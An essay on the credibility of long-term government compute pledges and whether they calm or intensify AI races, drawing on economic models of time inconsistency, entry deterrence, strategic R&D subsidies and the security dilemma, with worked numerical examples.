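# Long-Term Government Compute Commitments: Their Credibility and Their Effect on the AI Race

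## What a compute pledge is and when it is believed

A compute pledge is a government's public promise to fund or provide compute over several years. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America now make these pledges, partly to give their own scientists and companies access to scarce compute and partly because they fear falling behind other countries. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a pledge has its effect largely through how others respond. Companies decide whether to build data centres, and rival governments and frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) decide whether to spend more or less.

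A compute pledge changes what people do only if they believe it, and there is some reason to doubt such pledges. In October 2023 the British government announced an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. A new government shelved it in August 2024, after the university had spent £31 million on a building for it, as the BBC reported in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. That government later promised up to £750 million for a machine there, and construction began in June 2026, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre.

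Economists have studied promises of this kind for half a century, mostly about taxes and inflation, and their tools apply fairly well to compute. A promise is credible when the people who must act on it believe it because the government will still want to keep it, or will be unable to break it, when the time comes. Whether a credible pledge calms or intensifies competition in AI is a separate and harder question.

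### What governments promise

A state's simplest pledge is to buy a computer and let people use it. Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for *Computing Commons*, an Ada Lovelace Institute study, and sorted public compute into four types. Some governments run general-purpose supercomputers, as the US Department of Energy does. Others build machines specifically for AI, such as Britain's AI Research Resource. India's Open Cloud Compute project links smaller facilities, public or private, into a network. India also gives users vouchers to buy time from commercial providers.

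Governments also support companies that build their own data centres. They give grants, lend money, or guarantee private loans, promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. They also offer land, grid connections, cheap power or lower taxes. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), Uzbekistan offers data centres tax exemptions and discounted electricity, and India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators.

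These forms differ in how easily a government can go back on them. A government that pays a grant on the first day no longer controls the money. A loan is nearly as hard to reverse, because the money leaves at the start and it is then the borrower who has to keep a promise, to repay. A guarantee costs nothing until the project fails, and the government must then pay at a bad moment. India's tax holiday has to last through at least four general elections.

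The headline figure may also be much larger than the money set aside. In July 2026 the European Commission offered €10 billion for seven very large AI data centres, or "gigafactories", and hoped to attract another €20 billion of private money (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). About €1 billion of that €30 billion was committed, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

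### Why an honest promise may not hold

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a well-meaning and perfectly competent government would have trouble keeping its promises. This problem, called time inconsistency, arises when the best plan today is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre costs a company 100 to build and then earns it 70 over its life, after running costs. Researchers and others who pay little or nothing to use it gain a further 60. Without support the company would lose 30, so it would not build. The government promises it 40 on completion. Raising 40 in taxes discourages some work and investment elsewhere, which costs the economy 8. If the company builds and the government pays, the company gains 10 and the country as a whole gains 70 + 60 − 100 − 8 = 22.

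Once the data centre is built, the 100 cannot be recovered, and the company will keep running the machines to get the 70. Paying the 40 would then only move money from taxpayers to the company and lose 8 in the process. A government that cares equally about everyone does better by not paying, since the country gains 30 instead of 22. The company can foresee this before it builds, so it does not build, and the country gains nothing.

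Kydland and Prescott put the same point in two conditions. Let x₁ be what companies do now, x₂ what they do later, π₂ the policy the government carries out later, and S the welfare of society. A government that waits and then picks the best π₂ makes its choice where

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add a term to the left-hand side:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

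The factor ∂x₁/∂π₂ is the effect of the expected later policy on what companies do today. In the example, it is the effect of the promised 40 on the decision to build. When the later date comes, x₁ has already happened, so the government drops the whole term from its calculation. The two choices agree only if companies ignore future policy or if what they do today doesn't affect welfare, and neither is plausible for data centres.

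The Nobel committee found it striking that the problem arises even when government and citizens share the same aims and no unforeseen shock occurs (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, 2004). In its example, people decide how much to save before the government sets the tax on income from capital. Once they have saved, the tax can no longer discourage that saving, so a government that needs a lot of revenue takes all of the income. People expect this and save nothing.

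The same problem can lead a government to give too much support. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, nobody ought to build on a flood plain, but people do because they know that the government will then find it worthwhile to build dams. A government that promises to stop helping data centres after 2030 may face this problem if a region's jobs or a national AI programme depend on them by then. Companies that expect a rescue have reason to build more than the announced support would justify.

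Belief in a pledge also comes in degrees. In the example the company breaks even if it puts the chance of payment at three in four, since 70 + 0.75 × 40 = 100. If it puts the chance at only one in two, the government would have to promise 60 to get the same building. Making up for a poor reputation this way is expensive, and the larger sum is also more tempting to withhold, which partly defeats the purpose of raising it.

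The government needs a commitment device: a law, contract, treaty or institution that penalizes breaking the promise or makes it impossible. Kydland and Prescott suggested that the US Congress pass tax and monetary policy rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them for short-term reasons. Later economists, whose work the academy reviews, argued that a government may keep its word to protect its reputation, or hand the decision to an independent body such as a central bank.

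### Temptation, elections and events

A reversal occurs when a government cancels, cuts or rewrites a promise after others have begun to act on it. One cause is the temptation just described, which is present when the government would gain by breaking its promise even though its aims and the facts it knows have not changed.

The government that has to keep a compute pledge is often not the one that made it. A new government may think supercomputers are a poor use of money, or prefer to spend it on hospitals, and would never have made the promise. Companies take this into account before the election. Kydland and Prescott observe that a change of administration immediately shifts expectations about future policy, and with them the decisions people make today. Paying a company faster reduces this risk somewhat, but a minister's personal reputation does very little because the minister will have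 left office.

A government may also have reason to change its plans when chips improve, a recession empties the treasury, or a new model needs far less computing power than anyone expected. Davies and Vipra, writing weeks after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model, noted a live debate over what it meant for future compute demand. Cutting a programme after news like that may be the right decision, and a good promise would not rule it out. The academy makes the same point about monetary policy, where a rigid rule can do more harm than no rule, and a better rule sets out in advance how policy will respond to events. Davies and Vipra recommend something similar for public compute, with long-term targets and funding envelopes, and flexibility about delivery. But a clause that allows changes when circumstances change also gives an excuse to a government tempted to break its promise.

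In practice the causes overlap. When the Edinburgh project was cancelled, a different party had just taken office, its ministers blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments", and the university had already spent its building money. An outsider cannot tell from the cancellation alone which of these caused it, yet each calls for a different remedy.

### Sunk investment and hold-up

This matters because much of the spending on a data centre is sunk, meaning that the investor cannot recover it if the project stops. The building's shell, cooling plant and grid connection are worth little anywhere else. A company can move and sell the chips, but they lose value quickly as better ones appear.

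Hold-up occurs when one side worsens the terms after the other has sunk its investment. In the example, the government could not only withhold the 40 but also tax away nearly all of the 70, and the company would keep running the machines because it has no better use for its building. If the company could sell the chips abroad for 30, it would leave once the government left it with less than that, so the government could take at most 40 of the 70. The threat of hold-up is therefore weaker when the owner can move more of the investment.

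The World Bank describes the same shift under its older name, the "obsolescing bargain". Before building, a company can choose among countries and gets good terms. After building, the host government has more bargaining power, and can raise tax rates, reopen the deal on land or electricity, restrict where data is kept, or in extreme cases seize the assets. The Bank says companies fear sudden changes rather than regulation itself, since they regularly invest in heavily regulated places. They respond to that risk by demanding higher returns, committing for shorter periods, or staying away.

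Companies can also hold up governments, a risk that discussions of investor protection tend to leave out. A ministry that pays the whole grant in advance may find the company asking for more before it finishes the building. The World Bank notes that a commercial developer blocked in one country can move to another, whereas a government whose claim to AI independence depends on a domestic data centre cannot. Tying payments to stages of construction partly protects both sides, because neither the money paid nor the work done gets far ahead of the other.

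### Two races

A company that hopes to receive money from a compute pledge wants to know whether the money will come, while a rival wants to know whether the compute will exist and how to respond.

A competitor is racing when it gives up money, care or safety to go faster than it would choose to if its rivals went slower too. Fast growth alone is not racing. For example, a country that buys a supercomputer to forecast floods would want one even if no other country had one. A lab that cuts its safety tests short because a competitor is about to release a model is racing, and so is a government that pays for data centres it would consider a waste of money if its neighbours stopped building them.

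Labs are racing to train the most capable models, and the main risk is that they become less careful. The race between states is over which countries host the data centres and firms, and which countries depend on others. Its first cost is public money. Proponents of public compute often appeal to the race between states. Davies and Vipra report that they call the investments necessary because of "arms race" dynamics. The two races overlap because states court the labs. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, described Gulf states in 2026 attracting developers with energy and capital. It also found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than a single Amazon-Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

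A pledge can therefore intensify one race without affecting the other. If France pays a lab to build a data centre near Paris that the lab would otherwise have built in Texas, competition between states increases, but the lab has as much compute as before. Claims that pledges fuel "the AI race" are hard to assess until someone says which race they mean.

### Matching and giving way

A rival can respond to a compute commitment by spending more to match it, or by spending less. If one side commits D more to compute than it otherwise would have, and its rival changes its own spending by bD, total spending changes by (1 + b)D. The value of b is positive if the rival spends more and negative if it spends less.

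If D = 10 and b = −0.4, the rival cuts its spending by 4 and the total still rises by 6. With the same D and b = +0.5, the rival adds 5 and the total rises by 15. The last column of the table gives the change in the first side's lead over its rival, D − bD.

| Rival's reply | b | Rival's change | Change in total | Change in first side's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way by more than the commitment | −1.2 | −12 | −2 | +22 |
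| Gives way in part | −0.4 | −4 | +6 | +14 |
| Does not react | 0 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Matches in part | +0.5 | +5 | +15 | +5 |

With b = −0.4, the commitment deters the rival and widens the lead by 14, which a minister could fairly call a success, but total spending on AI compute still rises. Any negative b means the rival is deterred, but the total falls only if b is below −1, meaning that the rival cuts more than the first side adds. Total spending is only a rough measure of racing, since two labs with the same compute can differ greatly in how carefully they use it. Still, anyone who argues that a commitment calms the race by discouraging rivals first has to account for the fact that total spending can rise even when the rival cuts back.

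D counts only additional money, which may be far less than the headline amount, because public money that replaces what companies would have spent anyway adds nothing. The calculation also assumes that the first side stops at D, but most pledges set a minimum, not a maximum. If the first side responds to its rival's changes in the same proportion b, and the two keep responding until their spending settles, the total change is D/(1 − b). That is 20 instead of 15 for b = +0.5, and about 7 for b = −0.4.

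A cancelled pledge can still raise total spending, because a rival responds to what it believes and may do so before the pledged money is spent. Suppose a government pledges 10, a rival decides to spend 5 in response, and the government then cancels. If the rival has already spent its 5 on chips and buildings, the pledge has raised the total by 5.

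## The case that a firm commitment calms the race

The case that a firm compute pledge would calm the AI race combines arguments from economists who study how companies keep newcomers out of a market, British scientists frustrated by on-and-off funding, and writers on AI safety. No single author defends all of it. A pledge might convince rivals that it is too late to compete, or let everyone buy compute at a sensible pace. It might also leave a leader with time for safety work, or give the government leverage over the labs it supplies. The scientists and officials behind some of these arguments mostly wanted their own country to go faster, so the calming effect is an inference from what they wrote.

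### Deterrence

Suppose a government commits to so much compute that a rival expects to lose money by building its own. If the rival believes the machines will exist, it will not build, and the race will have one fewer competitor. Britain tried this with warships in the Naval Defence Act of 1889.

Spence (1977) argued in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* that established companies can keep newcomers out by owning enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. Capacity deters entry partly because the company cannot undo the spending. Spence allowed for some of the capacity to sit idle as long as nobody entered.

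Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, looked more closely at what the newcomer expects to happen after it enters. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, lays out Dixit's game in three stages: the established company chooses its capacity, the newcomer decides whether to enter, and then they sell. A company that has already paid for its capacity can produce each extra unit cheaply, so it will fight for sales it would otherwise have given up, and the newcomer knows this. But above a certain size, the established company would do better to leave part of its plant unused once a competitor had entered, so the newcomer ignores that part. For compute, this means that chips do not deter competitors if the government has no power or users for them.

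States complicate the picture because they may subsidise either side. *Geopolitics and International Trade Infrastructure* (Galiani, Paz y Miño and Torrens, 2021) models this with canals. One country, such as Panama, already has a canal, and another, such as Nicaragua, could build one. Each has a great power as an ally. The incumbent's ally promises a subsidy that it pays only if no second canal is built, and the newcomer's ally promises one that it pays only if the second canal is built. The incumbent then chooses its capacity, and the newcomer sees this and decides whether to build.

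With the values Galiani and colleagues use for their figures, the price of passage is 3.75 − Q/400 when total capacity is Q. Each unit of capacity costs 2.5, and a newcomer pays a further 100 to enter. An incumbent that faces no threat of entry builds 250. If the incumbent has built K, the most a newcomer can earn before the entry cost is (500 − K)²/1600, which is about 39 when K is 250. The newcomer therefore needs a subsidy of more than 61 to enter. To keep out a newcomer with a larger subsidy, the incumbent has to build until those earnings fall to the entry cost minus the subsidy. The table shows the capacity this requires for several subsidies.

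| Subsidy promised to the newcomer | Incumbent builds | Newcomer builds | Total | Incumbent's profit before any subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 0 | 250 | 156 |
| 84 | 340 | 0 | 340 | 136 |
| 96 | 420 | 0 | 420 | 84 |
| 99, incumbent's ally pays more than 32 | 460 | 0 | 460 | 46 |
| 99, incumbent's ally pays nothing | 250 | 125 | 375 | 78 |

In the last two rows, the incumbent earns 78 by letting the newcomer in and only 46 by keeping it out, so it lets the newcomer in unless its ally covers the difference. With that help, the incumbent builds far more than it would have wanted, and the newcomer never builds the second canal.

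Whether keeping the newcomer out calms the race depends on the size of the newcomer's subsidy. If the incumbent had stayed at 250 and let the newcomer in, total capacity would have been 375. Against a subsidy of 84, the incumbent adds 90 and the newcomer gives up 125, so b is about −1.4 and the total falls by 35. Against a subsidy of 96, the incumbent has to add 170 to make the newcomer give up the same 125, so b is about −0.7 and the total rises by 45. The total starts to rise when the subsidy exceeds about 90. (The paper's text says the price is always higher when the incumbent keeps the newcomer out, but its own formulas give a lower price above that point.) Galiani and colleagues welcome the extra capacity because it makes shipping cheaper for everyone, but someone worried about an AI race would be less pleased with it.

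The model's result is also awkward for most of the governments now making pledges, because a firm commitment by the side that is behind, as Britain and the European Union are, provokes more building. A firm commitment can discourage the other side when it comes from the side already ahead. The newcomer's ally pays nothing when deterrence succeeds, yet its promise is the reason the incumbent overbuilds. Galiani and colleagues then cap how large a promise others will believe. In the example, the promise changes nothing if the cap is below 61. Between 61 and about 97, the incumbent expands without help from its ally, and above 97 its ally may have to pay too.

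The real canals are weak evidence of deterrence. In 2013 Nicaragua gave a Hong Kong company a 100-year concession, and work began the following year. Panama finished an expansion in 2016 that doubled its canal's capacity, and the Nicaraguan project stopped. Galiani and colleagues attribute this to deterrence. But Panama's voters approved the expansion in 2006, seven years before the concession, so the Chinese-backed threat can hardly explain that decision. The Nicaraguan canal was also estimated to cost up to about $50 billion, almost ten times as much as Panama's expansion, and that alone might have stopped it. Others attribute the project's end to Panama's switch of diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing.

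Some rivals will not respond to prices. In the model, the newcomer's ally also gets a political benefit from having a canal on its side, and if it values that enough, it outbids the incumbent's ally and the second canal is built. A government that thinks AI will determine its military position or its independence will pay for data centres that lose money, and this is probably true of both the United States and China. A firm commitment is more likely to deter a mid-sized country hoping to host a frontier lab, or a start-up whose investors want a return.

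Being the incumbent can even be a weakness. Bagwell and Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (1996) adds fixed costs that a company can avoid by shutting down, as a data centre can avoid some of its staffing and power bills. A newcomer can then commit to so much capacity that the incumbent leaves, and the incumbent typically has to build less at the start to prevent this.

Companies also seem to rarely build spare capacity to keep rivals out. Economists who studied 38 chemical product industries found that incumbents seldom did so. To support the argument for compute, one would need to find a rival that dropped a funded plan after another side's commitment became believable, with no better explanation for the decision. The rival's cut would also have to be larger than the first side's addition.

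### Patience

A lab that expects a compute shortage next year buys this year. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) describe Chinese buyers keen to hoard chips such as Nvidia's H20, and take this as a sign that American export controls are causing shortages. If buyers rush because they doubt future supply, a government commitment that removes the doubt should let them wait until they need the compute. Each buyer who stops rushing also leaves more chips, power and engineers for the others, who then have less reason to rush.

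British scientists are familiar with this doubt. Coveney and Highfield (2023), in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute*, recall that in 2010 the research council in charge announced there would be no national supercomputer after 2012. Coveney led the protest and the science minister found about £600 million, but the effort lost momentum when the minister left. They wrote that researchers have to lobby, petition and plead special cases repeatedly. After the Edinburgh cancellation, Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, asked for a long-term vision that would outlast "political whim".

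Matt Clifford, an adviser commissioned by the new government, took up the point in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Its first recommendation was a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". The department agreed, but undertook only to produce a ten-year roadmap. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) included up to £2 billion until 2030 and promised multi-year funding to prevent "cliff-edges". The government behind it left office in 2026, so most of that promise is left for later governments to keep.

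These people wanted better science and a stronger economy, and officials justified the spending by talking about a race. Keir Starmer wrote in his foreword to the government's response that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast".

Still, a buyer who is sure of the money has good reason to wait. Clifford assumed that by 2030 a pound spent on AI chips would buy eight times as much computation and need a quarter of the power. A university that knew it would have £50 million in 2030 might reasonably rent a little compute now and buy later. Uncertainty about prices strengthens the case for waiting. Ruble (2019), in *Preemption with an endogenously sunk cost*, found that when the price of capital moves unpredictably, the value of waiting overrides the motive to invest early and keep a rival out.

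This argument fails if most of the benefit goes to whoever gets there first. A footnote to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* assumes that compute requirements will keep growing fourfold each year, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. That is far more than an eightfold gain from cheaper chips or the twentyfold expansion that Britain plans for its public AI machines. A lab that waited would fall behind the frontier, even if it were certain of its compute in 2030. Waiting suits people who need compute for other work, such as modelling the climate or testing drugs, but they were hardly racing anyway.

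A laboratory with a secure budget may still be unable to get chips. If ten governments guarantee their laboratories a budget for 2030, each laboratory still has to find a supplier, and the guarantees may only lengthen the queue. A pledge does more to calm buyers when the government has already reserved the chips.

The hoarding in China supports half of the argument, that fear of scarcity brings purchases forward. Supporting the other half would require a case in which a believable pledge led labs to order chips and grid connections later or in smaller amounts. Orders from universities wouldn't be enough, because the argument is about companies that compete at the frontier.

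### Time for safety work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that making very capable AI safe may take months of extra work at a critical time, which a country could spare if it were two years ahead of its rival but not if it were only two months ahead. He therefore wanted the United States to build enormous amounts of compute at home and protect its labs' secrets, so that its lead would be long enough to do this work.

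In this argument, a government pledge is one way to secure the lead. For the argument to work, the pledge has to add compute, the added compute has to create a lead that rivals can't quickly close, and the leader then has to choose to be careful. People tend to debate the first two conditions and assume the third.

But a lab that is a year ahead could use the year to widen the gap to two years instead of testing more, and its investors may well prefer that. A government that has funded the lead in the name of national strength will find it hard to tell voters that the money is now paying for delay. The people in charge may also never feel that the lead is secure, since they see their own problems up close and can only guess at their rival's progress. Models of subsidised labs and evidence about how leaders behave could help show how a subsidy changes a lab's choice between speed and care.

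The argument is also hard to reconcile with deterrence. Capacity discourages a newcomer only if the newcomer expects the incumbent to compete with it. If the leader sets aside a third of its compute for safety research, the rival may conclude that it has room to compete.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a different difficulty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), arguing that a state reaching for a decisive lead would give its rivals a reason to sabotage its AI projects. If they are right, rivals would be most likely to interfere with the country that most needs an undisturbed year or two.

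A more modest version of the argument does not depend on a lead. A government can reserve some of its own compute for safety researchers. The British roadmap guarantees dedicated access for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argued in early 2024 that academics needed more computing power to do their best work on controlling and understanding AI systems. Stanford then had a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to own 350,000 by the end of the year. The newsletter called for Congress to fund a national research resource, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over six years.

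A long commitment helps here, because a research group cannot hire for a five-year programme on one year's computing time. But the group's results slow labs down only if the labs adopt them, and a technique that makes models easier to control may make companies more willing to release those models. I would test the stronger version of the argument by looking at how labs behave when their lead has grown, especially whether they test for longer before release and give safety a larger share of their compute.

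### Leverage

A government that supplies compute every year can base each allocation on how the lab behaved the year before, while a government that pays a single grant can set terms only once. A lab that wants to keep receiving compute might accept outside testing or limits on what it trains, even if it would have refused them for a single grant.

Public programmes already set conditions. EuroHPC, the European Union's shared supercomputing programme, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and offers researchers free access. Nagar and Eaves note that companies can also use the machines if they commit to publishing their results. Clifford proposed a broader bargain for Britain, in which a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, would offer frontier companies investment, data centre sites, valuable public data and help with recruiting. "In exchange", the unit should secure for the country a share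 of the economic gains and influence over how frontier AI is governed. When the government summarised the unit in its response, it listed the help on offer but did not mention this exchange.

But a lab will accept a government's terms only if it needs the compute. The British roadmap puts the large cloud companies' spending on compute infrastructure at more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, against Britain's £2 billion over about five years. A frontier lab that dislikes the terms can buy compute elsewhere, so the companies that accept them will tend to be smaller, and their conduct matters less to the race.

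A government may also be unwilling to carry out its threat. Clifford wanted the state to create "national champions", and a minister who has spent years promoting one will be reluctant to cut off its compute over a missed safety test. The lab can foresee this, just as people who build on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain expect the government to build dams. Also, the more firmly a government has promised compute to a particular lab, the less it can threaten to withhold.

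EuroHPC's arrangement suggests a way around this. The budget runs for seven years, but each user has to apply, so the government can commit firmly to the total budget while staying strict about who gets computing time. When other applicants are waiting, it can turn one away without leaving the machines idle.

The government's leverage would calm the race only if its conditions dealt with testing, security or the pace of development. A duty to publish spreads knowledge, which is good for science but may help competitors catch up faster. Evidence of this leverage would be a lab that changed its behaviour to keep its allocation, or a government that withdrew compute from a lab it had championed.

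## The case that a firm commitment intensifies the race

Trade economists have argued since the 1980s that a government can gain by committing to support its own company against a foreign one, but that when two governments do this, both lose. Scholars of international relations add that a rival may see a firm commitment as a threat. Several recent papers apply this reasoning to AI, but mostly to a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Their conclusions hold only partly for a pledge to buy supercomputers for universities.

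### A subsidy game in three stages

Spencer and Brander (1983), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, asked why governments subsidise the research and development (R&D) of companies that compete abroad. In their game, two companies from different countries sell similar products to customers in other countries. The governments set their R&D subsidies, then the companies choose how much R&D to do, and finally how much to produce. R&D makes each unit cheaper to produce. Spencer and Brander note that the companies could just as well be choosing how much capital to install, so the game fits compute fairly well.

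Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price of an AI service is 100 minus the total number of units the two companies sell. A unit of the service costs 63 to supply, and each unit of R&D lowers that cost by 1. Doing x units of R&D costs 4x²/3, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

Each company chooses its R&D by working backwards from the sales that will follow. Once the R&D is done, each company sells (37 + 2 × its own R&D − its rival's R&D)/3 units and earns the square of that number, before subtracting the cost of its R&D. A company without a subsidy therefore does best with (37 − its rival's R&D)/4 units of R&D. If neither company has a subsidy, each does 7.4 units of R&D and earns 146 after R&D costs.

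Now country A's government promises its company 2.67 for each unit of R&D. Company A does 9 units and company B cuts back to 7. Company A earns 172, but 24 of that comes from taxpayers, so country A gains 148. The table shows this case and what happens when both governments subsidize R&D.

| Policy | A's R&D | B's R&D | Country A gains | Country B gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 7.4 | 7.4 | 146 | 146 |
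| Only A subsidises | 9 | 7 | 148 | 131 |
| Both subsidise | 8.5 | 8.5 | 133 | 133 |
| Both tax R&D at the best joint rate | 3.4 | 3.4 | 166 | 166 |

Company A could have announced 9 units without any subsidy, but company B would not have believed it. If B does 7 units, an unsubsidised A earns most by doing 7.5, and B can work that out. The subsidy makes 9 units the most profitable choice for A, so B has to take that figure seriously. By moving first, a government can change what its company will want to do before the rival makes its plans.

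Country B's government has the same incentive. When both subsidise, each country gains 133, less than it had at the start, but if one government dropped its subsidy alone, its country's gain would fall to about 131. Even without subsidies, the companies do more R&D than would maximise their joint profits, because each uses it to take sales from the other, and subsidies lead them to do even more. Customers in other countries benefit because prices fall. Spencer and Brander predicted that a government would subsidise if no other did, but would be willing to negotiate limits once others retaliated.

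Spencer and Brander's game depends on the explicit assumption that governments can commit themselves. They defend this assumption by arguing that governments are slow to change taxes and subsidies and have a reputation to protect across many policies. They also suggest in a footnote that the R&D phase is short, so a government would not have to maintain the subsidy for long, but this argument does not apply to a ten-year compute pledge.

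### Promises that companies see through

Leahy and Neary (1995), in *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy without Government Commitment*, dropped that assumption. They gave the home government both an R&D subsidy and an export subsidy, and varied whether it could commit to them. Both subsidies and the home country's welfare are higher when the government can credibly commit than when it cannot. The government also gains if it breaks its promise unexpectedly, but welfare is lowest if companies foresee the broken promise.

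The example above gives the same ranking if R&D costs three times as much and only the home government acts. (At the original R&D cost, the subsidies would drive the foreign company out of the market.) The government sets its R&D policy before the companies do any R&D, and pays the export subsidy afterwards. It taxes R&D in every case because its company already does too much, so a "higher" R&D subsidy here means a lower tax.

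| Home government's promise | Export subsidy paid per unit | Tax per unit of R&D | Home R&D | Foreign R&D | Home country gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy at all | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 151.6 |
| Makes a promise and keeps it | 11.7 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 180.4 |
| Breaks it by surprise | 10.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 180.8 |
| Cannot make a promise | 10.2 | 19.2 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 177.7 |
| Breaks it as companies expect | 11.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 163.2 |

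If a government can commit to a policy, it promises a large export subsidy, partly to discourage the foreign company from doing R&D. Once the foreign company has cut its R&D, that reason disappears, and the government would rather pay 10.2 than the promised 11.7. If nobody expected the change, the government keeps the benefit of the promise and saves some of the cost, so it does slightly better by breaking the promise than by keeping it, though this is unlikely to work twice.

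If a government cannot commit, its company knows that doing more R&D now will make the government want to pay a larger export subsidy later, so the company has a reason to do too much. The government needs a heavy tax to prevent this, and still ends up slightly worse off than if it could commit.

The outcome is worst when the government sets its R&D tax as though companies believed its promise, but they do not. Facing a tax of only 7.1, the home company does 4.7 units of R&D instead of 2.7 to raise its later subsidy, so the country pays for R&D done mainly to extract money from its own treasury.

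For compute, this suggests that a half-believed pledge could be worse than an openly uncertain one. A government might announce a ten-year programme and relax its planning rules and grant conditions on the assumption that companies trust it. If companies instead expect ministers to revise the programme in favour of whoever has already built most, they will hurry to build.

The example fits poorly with the claim that credibility itself intensifies a race. The two companies together do 4.1 units of R&D when the government keeps its promise, 4.4 when it cannot make one, and 6.2 when they expect it to break its promise. Credibility raises total R&D in the first game, where the government can subsidise only R&D, but lowers it here, where the government also supports sales. Most compute pledges pay for building, so they are closer to the first game, although a government that promises to be a long-term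 customer of a domestic lab also supports its sales.

Credibility doesn't always make subsidies larger. Neary and O'Sullivan (1999), in *Beat 'em or Join 'em?*, studied a government that can subsidise only exports. If the government can't commit in advance, its subsidy is considerably larger because the home company invests heavily to attract it, and the country may end up poorer than if the government had done nothing. They suggest capping the subsidy rate or the total amount paid. A cap on a compute programme would protect taxpayers in the same way, and a foreign government would know how far the programme could go.

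### The security dilemma

Governments worry about being dominated by rivals as well as about lost profits. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Officials in Beijing might see such an American commitment as an attempt to dominate them, whatever its purpose.

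Jervis (1978) gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. The other states respond, and every state may end up less secure than before. Jervis argued that the dilemma is weaker when defending is easier than attacking, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

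Peaceful and hostile uses of compute are hard to tell apart because the same data centre can run hospital software, design drugs or train a model that breaks into foreign networks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that outsiders cannot easily count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may fear that the other is about to overtake it. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American commitment could start the race that its supporters say is already under way.

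A firm promise also makes it harder to back down. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show other states that a commitment is serious. They can sink costs by spending money up front, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer at home if they fail to follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war. A government sinks costs when it pays for a data centre today, and ties its hands when it stakes its reputation on a ten-year AI plan or writes the plan into law.

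Suppose country A binds itself to a large build-out, and country B then offers to slow down if A does too. A's government may want to accept, but it would have to break contracts or admit defeat to its voters. B can foresee this and may not make the offer. If A had only spent money on machines, it could still leave them idle or use them for something B doesn't mind.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) take the argument furthest in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. Under those assumptions, a rival would have reason to sabotage an American project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued, unless it could erase the lead by stealing the research. A firm commitment makes either response more urgent, since the rival cannot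 hope that Congress will lose interest.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if the probability p that the other will do so is above 1/9, since 10p then exceeds 2p + (1 − p). This threshold is low because of the payoffs they chose, and raising the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 9 would raise it to 1/2.

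A binding, unconditional promise to race would remove any chance that the government making it will hold back, leaving its rival no reason to hold back either. A promise to hold back if the rival does could have the opposite effect, and Katzke and Futerman offer it as one way to build trust. Most compute pledges include no condition about what rivals do, so they lack this advantage.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a country's fear of a rival's AI can outweigh its fear of losing control of its own. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider losing control and being at China's mercy equally bad, they will build. On this reasoning, they would hold back only if they put the chance of a Chinese system below 10%, and a believable Chinese commitment to build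 one would raise their estimate.

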